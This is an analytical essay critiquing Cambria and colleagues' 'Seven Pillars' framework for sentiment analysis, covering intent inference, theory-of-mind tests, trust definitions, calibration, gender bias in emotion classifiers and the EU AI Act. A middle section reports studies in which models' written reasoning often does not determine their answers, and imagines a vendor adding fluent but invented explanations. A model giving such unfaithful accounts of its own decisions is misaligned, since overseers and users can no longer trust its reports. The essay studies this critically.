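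Language models train on huge amounts of text. One argument holds that they cannot learn from text alone how words relate to what people intend, because nobody can learn a relation between two things by studying only one of them, so the models "will necessarily lack the relevant intentionality", however well they write. Cambria and colleagues connect this to hallucination, the production of fluent but false answers, and conclude that people must supervise language models in critical tasks.

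In the example, two pairs in $M$ share the same expression, so no reader, human or machine, can get the intent from $e$ alone. A person also uses context, such as knowing that the last update deleted the customer's contacts. We can repair the definition by making understanding depend on both the expression and its context, but then it matters how much of the context is in the text.

Often quite a lot of it is. Suppose that 30% of the people who write "Great, another update" are sarcastic. Of these, 40% go on to mention something that broke, compared with 2% of the sincere ones. (These numbers are made up.) If the next sentence is "Now my contacts are gone", the probability of sarcasm rises to

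$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 0.90$$

A model therefore predicts the next sentence better if it separates the two kinds of writer, although it never sees an intent. Other texts discuss sarcasm by name, so the model can also learn the term. The Seven Pillars paper partly concedes this by saying that hallucination can result "if" the training data do not directly associate $e$ and $i$, which implies that the data sometimes do.

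A defender of this argument can answer that sorting messages into two groups is different from understanding what a complaint is. That may be right, but the original claim was that a model cannot infer intent from expression, not that inferring it falls short of understanding.

The argument also assumes that the model has been trained only on text. A model trained on captioned photographs can link "apple" to what apples look like. This partly achieves what the paper calls symbol grounding, though a photograph of an apple doesn't show what someone meant by mentioning it. Human feedback comes closer to capturing intent. If a chatbot replies "Glad you like it!" to the sarcastic customer, raters will mark the answer down, and training then moves the model away from that reading. A system that takes actions gets another kind of evidence, because users usually object when they don't get what they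 asked for. This doesn't prove that such systems understand people, but the argument from text-only training doesn't cover them.

SenticNet has trouble meeting the same standard. Its definitions end in superprimitives such as HAVE, which are symbols too. The Seven Pillars paper calls defining words this way grounding, yet its own account of grounding depends on the colour, taste and smell of an actual apple. Readers can use their experience to supply the meaning of HAVE, just as they can with a language model's output, and people with intentions wrote both SenticNet's definitions and the model's training text. SenticNet is easier to inspect than a language model, but its symbols are no closer to a speaker's intent.

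### Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether someone can work out what others think. In one example, Maya puts a sandwich in the fridge and leaves, and Tom moves it to his bag. A child who says that Maya will look in the fridge has understood that she can believe something false. Children usually pass this test at around age four.

*Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that Cambria co-wrote, describes a comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It had trouble with faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it, as when a guest insults curtains the host has just chosen. The score doesn't show whether the model missed the insult or avoided committing to an answer about what the guest knew. The review also cites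 a study in which language models performed about as well as six-year-olds on false beliefs. The two findings are somewhat at odds, perhaps because the models and test items were different.

Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the window closed. A listener who realises this has gone from $e$ to $i$, which counts as understanding under the definition in the Seven Pillars paper. GPT-4's success with such indirect requests counts against a general claim that language models can't recover what people mean. It doesn't show that text alone is enough, because GPT-4 was also trained with human feedback.

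Mao and colleagues remain doubtful. They write that generative AI lacks subjective awareness and intentional understanding, and that researchers who test only behaviour may mistake mimicry for reasoning about minds. The worry about mimicry is reasonable, because a model, unlike a four-year-old, may have been trained on many versions of the sandwich story. New stories with unfamiliar twists would help to distinguish mimicry from reasoning. No answer could show whether a model is aware of anything, but psychologists credit children with theory of mind based on their answers.

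GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these results are more likely to understate than overstate what 2026 models can do on the same tests.

### Reading people and helping them

A system that recognises a person's intention may still do nothing useful with it, or may use it against them. If a shop's assistant infers that a user buys things when anxious, it could suggest waiting a day, or it could say that only two are left in stock. Both responses rely on the same inference, and the shop will probably choose between them according to its own interests.

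The earlier work on intention awareness went beyond serving users. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that a system can use it to reason about adversaries as well as teammates. *User, Usage and Usability* applies it to computer security, where the system needs to tell legitimate users from attackers. An employee who copies thousands of files at midnight may be backing them up or stealing them. To stop a theft, the system has to recognise the intention behind the copying, and most people would want it to.

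In the 2020 patent, Howard and Cambria go further and propose a system to predict what a person will do. It would classify the person's personality from public social media posts and combine this with facial expressions, speech and data from devices that monitor behaviour, including keyboards and body sensors. The uses they list include better search results and the early detection of post-traumatic stress disorder, but also "cognitive profiling" and judging the quality of a person's intentions. They also mention earlier research on predicting the beliefs and behaviour of whole populations in a military theatre. In several of these uses, the person being analysed is not the customer and may not know about the analysis.

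This affects how much falling back on profiling can build trust. If an assistant tells a user "I assume you want this before six", the user can correct it immediately, but they can't correct a personality score they never see. The more accurately that score predicts their behavior, the more useful it is to someone who wants to steer them. Under the intention pillar, systems should find out what users are doing and why, but the pillar doesn't limit what a system's owner may do with that information.

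## What makes a system trustworthy and how to check it

Trustworthiness, the last of the seven pillars, concerns whether people should rely on a system that reads their feelings and intentions. Cambria and his co-authors have set different tests for this over the years, some much easier to pass than others.

### From three faults to five claims

In the abstract for his 2017 keynote, on the University of Rhode Island's site, Cambria lists the same three faults of machine learning as in the OpenGov Asia interview: dependency, consistency and transparency. He doesn't mention trust. He adds that machine learning alone can only make a "good guess", because it picks up correlations and decides by probability.

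By 2022 the three faults had become five: dependency, reproducibility, trustworthiness, interpretability and explainability. In the SenticNet 7 paper, Cambria and colleagues aim to overcome all of them and describe their system as:

- unsupervised, because it needs no labelled training data and doesn't depend on the domain;
- reproducible, because people can record and repeat each reasoning step;
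- interpretable, because they can see how words become primitives;
- trustworthy, because each "positive" or "negative" comes with a confidence score;
- explainable, because the system links each output to emotions and to the concepts that convey them.

The claim of domain independence is hard to reconcile with SenticVec's separate scores for different text collections. The finished system can fairly be called reproducible, but the method for comparing concepts' emotions starts from random numbers, so a second team rebuilding the system could get somewhat different groups of concepts unless it used the same numbers.

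The claim about trustworthiness is the weakest, because neural classifiers usually give a probability for each label too. If a score were enough to make a system trustworthy, the opaque systems that Cambria criticised in 2017 would already qualify.

(The word has yet another meaning in the MuSe 2020 challenge, on SenticNet's list of publications, where "trustworthiness detection" means judging how trustworthy a speaker in a video seems.)

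### Confidence and accuracy

Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 reviews and report 90% confidence every time. The first is right about 900 reviews and the second about 700. A user who sees only the scores can't tell which is better. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

The first classifier is calibrated on these reviews, and the second is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If a company sends every review with a score below 80% to a person, that person will see none of the second classifier's 300 mistakes.

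Checking calibration requires labelled examples, even for a system that was built without them. A perfectly calibrated system can still be useless. If half of all reviews are positive, a program that always answers "positive, 50%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

In the Seven Pillars paper, Cambria and colleagues treat the confidence score as one aid to interpretability, but call it pointless if it comes from "the wrong parameters". They don't say which parameters are wrong, but one bad choice would be how closely a word matches a primitive. If a customer complains, "Great, another update", the word "great" might still match a positive primitive at 97%.

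### Trust as a relation

The Seven Pillars paper also has a more philosophical account of trust, which draws on earlier work by one of its authors. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, begins with a theory from Diego Gambetta. Let $m$ be the probability that person A gives to B's doing what A needs, and let $n$ be the lowest probability A will accept. Then A trusts B if and only if

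$$m \geq n$$

A phone company that needs a classifier to catch 90% of angry customers trusts one it believes will catch 93%, but a crisis line that needs 99% doesn't trust it.

Sceptics reply that this describes reliance, not trust. People whose computer fails to save a document are disappointed, but it would be strange for them to feel betrayed. Trust seems to require that A also expects the action *of* B, meaning that A thinks B ought to do it. Chen suggests that the trustee might be a whole "AI ecosystem", including the people who design and run the system. This fits sentiment analysis rather well, since a customer can sensibly resent the company that used a classifier but not the classifier itself.

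Cambria and colleagues repeat the threshold theory in 2023. In the copy on SenticNet's website, they then write that it is arguable that the threshold "will be met, given the twin phenomena of hallucination and behavioral drift". Behavioural drift occurs when further training improves a model on some tasks and makes it worse at others. The authors probably meant that the threshold will *not* be met, because both phenomena are reasons to expect less of a model and so should lower $m$. The printed version could be true if hallucinations were so convincing that users kept trusting the model, but nothing nearby suggests this reading. The slip has little effect on their argument, because they go on to argue that trust is more than a threshold "in any case".

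They define trustworthiness as a relation with five terms, $R(A, B, \varphi, \psi, G)$. Chen's version had four, without $\psi$. Here it is for a phone company that is choosing between two invented classifiers:

| Term | Meaning | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The one who trusts | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| B | The one A trusts | A system that lists the concepts behind each label | A neural network that gives only the label |
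| φ | The action | Sorting reviews by polarity | Sorting reviews by polarity |
| ψ | A relevant quality that A may judge present or absent | Explainability: present | Explainability: absent |
| G | The goal that makes the action desirable | Helping unhappy customers | Helping unhappy customers |

If one system has more of every relevant quality than another, and all else is equal, A has a *pro tanto* reason to trust it more, which other considerations can outweigh. This rule ranks the classifiers in the table only if they sort reviews equally well. If the first is right 84% of the time and the second 91%, it doesn't rank them. The relation has no units or weights, so it can't measure trustworthiness, although the paper introduces the pillar as measuring a degree.

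The 2023 definition also blurs the difference between being trusted and deserving trust. In 2021 Chen defined trust as A's state of mind, and trustworthiness as a quality in B that makes it appropriate. In the 2023 definition, $\psi$ is a quality that A *judges* to be present. Suppose the vendor of the second classifier adds a feature that writes a fluent but invented reason for each label. The head of customer service may now judge that the classifier is explainable, although its decisions are as opaque as before. Chen had warned of a similar trick, in which designers give robots the kind of face that people instinctively trust.

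The definition would work better if it required B to actually possess $\psi$, but then someone would have to check that B does. Chen proposed rewarding AI systems for earning the esteem of users and reliable third parties, so that being counted on gives them a reason to perform. This could go wrong in the same way, since a convincing false explanation may earn as much esteem as a true one.

Chen also attributed more to machines in 2021, arguing that AI systems can at least derive intentionality from the people who make and use them. The 2023 paper denies that language models have the relevant intentionality, based on its argument about expressions and intents.

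### Plausible and faithful explanations

Cambria and colleagues define explainability as a model's ability to describe its decisions so that a user can correct the output or the model. They define interpretability as the user's ability to understand the model's inner workings, for instance by seeing which inputs matter most or what happens when they change. They later criticize current methods for interpreting a finished model because these merely find correlations between inputs and outputs. This is a little unfair to methods that change the inputs, because changing an input and observing the output is an experiment. It shows that the input matters, though not what the model does with it. *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, which Cambria co-wrote with Xue, Zhang and others, instead examines the numbers a model computes on the way to a sentiment label.

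Cambria and his coauthors want to judge explanations by two qualities. An explanation is plausible if people find it acceptable, and faithful if it reflects how the model made its decision. Say a classifier marks "my Nokia died in two days" as negative and gives "died" as the reason. Most people would accept that. But if replacing "Nokia" with another brand turns the label positive, the brand influenced the decision and the explanation left it out.

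Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, tested the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Cambria was a co-author. They used Llama-2, a 2023 model, on three sets of questions that need everyday knowledge, and compared five ways of prompting it. They ran four tests:

1. Reword the reasoning. The answer should stay the same.
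2. Insert a mistake into the reasoning. The answer should change if the model relies on what it wrote.
3. Edit the question so that another answer becomes correct. The new reasoning should mention the edit.
4. Train a small model with the reasoning. If the reasoning is useful, the small model should get better at the task.

In the authors' own method, Llama-2 writes ten chains of reasoning and takes the majority answer. The method then picks one chain that led to this answer, using two scores added together: the model's own estimate of how well the chain fits the question and answer, and the share of key words they have in common. These are the results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, for different ways of picking the chain:

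| How they picked the chain | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after a mistake | Reasoning ignored the edited question | Small model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.10% | 62.17% | 6.44% | 11.87 |
| Highest probability | 1.80% | 61.80% | 6.60% | 12.59 |
| Shared key words | 1.56% | 70.83% | 5.04% | 14.88 |
| Fit | 2.38% | 69.99% | 5.46% | 13.46 |
| Fit and key words | 1.20% | 61.24% | 3.81% | 16.97 |

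The model kept its answer between 29% and 39% of the time after a mistake was added to its reasoning, so the written reasoning often didn't determine the answer. Not all of these cases show unfaithful reasoning, because GPT-3.5 wrote the mistakes and some may have been harmless or easy to notice. The other test of faithfulness, which edits the questions, gives much better results, but it is lenient because reasoning fails only if it shares no words with the edit.

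Yeo and colleagues' combined method does best on three measures and worst on the one about mistakes. They attribute the worst result to the method's higher accuracy, since a model that is usually right changes its answer less. But the method also chooses the explanation after the vote, so it can find a reasoning chain that suits the answer better but can't change how the model reached that answer.

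The largest version of Llama-2 was the least likely to change its answers. With the combined method, the version with 7 billion parameters changed its answer after 70.62% of mistakes, compared with 61.24% for the version with 70 billion. These results cover a single family of old models, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Yeo and colleagues compared a single model that writes both the explanation and the answer with a pair of models that each do one job. When they swapped in explanations from other questions, the pair's performance dropped less than the single model's, which suggests that the pair's answering model relied less on the explanation. Splitting a system into readable steps doesn't guarantee that the later steps use the earlier ones.

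*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unfaithful reasoning can make users in law, medicine and finance overestimate how interpretable a model is. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose using logic to avoid this problem. Their program answers a question by constructing a proof, and the proof is the explanation. For example, it concludes that Pengu doesn't fly because Pengu is a penguin and penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly.

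This is about as faithful as an explanation can be, and it comes from a separate group that also considers commonsense central to trust. But in their chatbots, a language model first translates the user's words into logic. If it translates the sarcastic remark about deadlines as "the author likes deadlines", the program will reach a false conclusion, even though its proof faithfully shows how it got there.

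### Bias in emotion detection

Even a faithful explanation can hide a bias. In *The Biases of Pre-Trained Language Models*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), including Cambria, studied classification in which a language model fills in a blank. For example, a program might add "It was ___" to a review and label the review positive if the model prefers "great" and negative if it prefers "terrible". They found that the results depend on the number of labels, the label words, the wording and position of the prompt, and the grammatical form of the emotion words, none of which has anything to do with what the reviewer felt. The 2017 complaint about consistency therefore applies to prompts too.

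*Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes tests of five prompt designs with six, three and two groups of emotions. The prompts include a request for percentages and a request for the opposite of the emotion in the text. Comparing the groupings doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer labels, because the emotions covered also change. The three-group version uses only love, fear and surprise, and the two-group version leaves out fear and surprise.

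The largest recent study concerns the writer's gender. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used about 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag each post with their own mood. They counted two kinds of classifier error: labeling a negative post positive or the reverse, and labeling an emotional post neutral. They preregistered their main analysis.

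For positive and negative sentiment, the first kind of error was significantly more common for men in all 18 comparisons. For five broader emotions it was more common in 43 of 45, and for single mood tags in 115 of 144. It was never significantly more common for women. Language models, which the researchers added later, showed the same pattern.

People also made more errors on men's texts. In another dataset, annotators guessed which emotion had been removed from a description of an event, and they were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. Classifiers trained on labels from people like these could learn the same bias. Alternatively, men may put fewer clues into their texts, which would limit how much a better classifier could help. Smirnov and colleagues don't settle the cause. The posts they studied are in English and date from 2011 to 2019, and they didn't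 test the larger commercial models.

They also calculate how far the bias could mislead someone who compares two groups. If the error rate is $e$ for women and $e + \Delta$ for men, a group of women will seem more emotional than an equally emotional group of men by

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)} - 1$$

Error rates of 20% and 28% give a difference of 0.80/0.72 − 1, or about 11%. The difference was above 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood, and it reached about 50%. These are extreme cases, because the formula compares a group of only women with a group of only men. If one group is 70% women and the other 30%, error rates of 20% and 28% produce a difference of about 4%.

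This matters for Cambria's argument because the dictionaries were biased too. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) recommends dictionary-based systems as an ideologically neutral alternative to machine learning. They may be politically neutral, but someone could read every entry in a dictionary without noticing that it works less well for men, because the entries contain no information about who wrote the text. Confidence scores can also hide this bias. A classifier that reports 90% confidence but is right for 95% of women's texts and 85% of men's looks perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two.

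### Human control and audits

The Seven Pillars paper recommends active learning to keep people in charge. In this method, the system selects the examples that would improve it most, often those where its predictions are least certain, and people label them. An overconfident system will select too few of its mistakes. If the reviewers read men's emotions less accurately, as the annotators did, their corrections will carry the same bias. Human review is most useful when the reviewer has better information than the system, such as the customer's own account of what they meant.

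Cambria and colleagues also call for regular audits to find biases and errors, but don't say how large an audit should be. If the true error rates are the annotators' 27.8% and 23.6%, an auditor who checks 100 texts by men and 100 by women has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the difference, which is too wide to detect a gap of 4.2 points. With 2,500 texts from each group, the margin is about 2.4 points, which is enough. The auditor also needs to know each writer's gender and what they really felt, and companies often have neither.

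### Emotion recognition has to earn trust

In 2016 Cambria presented emotion as something AI needed to resemble human intelligence, but by 2025 emotion recognition itself needed justifying. In *Explicable Artificial Intelligence for Affective Computing*, the introduction to a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Mao, Cambria and colleagues (2025) warn that opaque models raise urgent problems of trust, accountability and ethics as AI spreads into finance, policymaking and mental health. Newton Howard, Cambria's co-author on intention awareness, is one of the editors. Mao and colleagues take the seven pillars as their guide and want "explicability" to go beyond transparent algorithms and draw on cognitive science, the humanities and ethics. They write that affective AI should be "a partner in meaning-making rather than a mere inference engine".

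That last phrase is hard to turn into a test. Detecting depression, one of the issue's subjects, shows why a test is necessary. Imagine that 50 of 1,000 users are depressed, and that a system recognises 90% of them and clears 90% of everyone else. It flags 45 depressed people and 95 who aren't depressed, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false even though it is 90% accurate. A clear explanation of each alarm might help a doctor separate the true alarms from the false ones, but the user still needs to know how often the alarms are wrong and what happens to people after the system flags them.

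Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the problem differently in *FG 2025 TrustFAA Workshop*. Their workshop on systems that read faces centres on fairness, explainability and safety, and its topics include privacy and uncertainty. They cite SenticNet 8 in connection with interpretability. Their list is easier to audit than a five-term relation because researchers can test for most of its items separately.

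The law now covers some of this. David Johnson, a researcher interviewed in TRR 318's *Assessing Mental Health with AI*, says that emotion recognition systems are highly regulated under the EU AI Act. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition that the Act allows generally counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Whoever uses it must normally tell the people exposed to it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 through an amendment covered in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

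The Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't cover text. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and typing patterns but not the meaning of words. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices therefore treat sentiment analysis of written text as outside the ban. An employer would break the ban by inferring employees' moods from their voices on the phone, but apparently not by inferring them from the wording of emails, though data protection law would still apply. Text analysis can also be high-risk for other reasons, such as when an employer uses it to filter job applications. SenticNet's work on written reviews is largely outside the Act's rules on emotion, but the system in Howard and Cambria's 2020 patent would fall under them because it also uses facial expressions, speech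 and body sensors.
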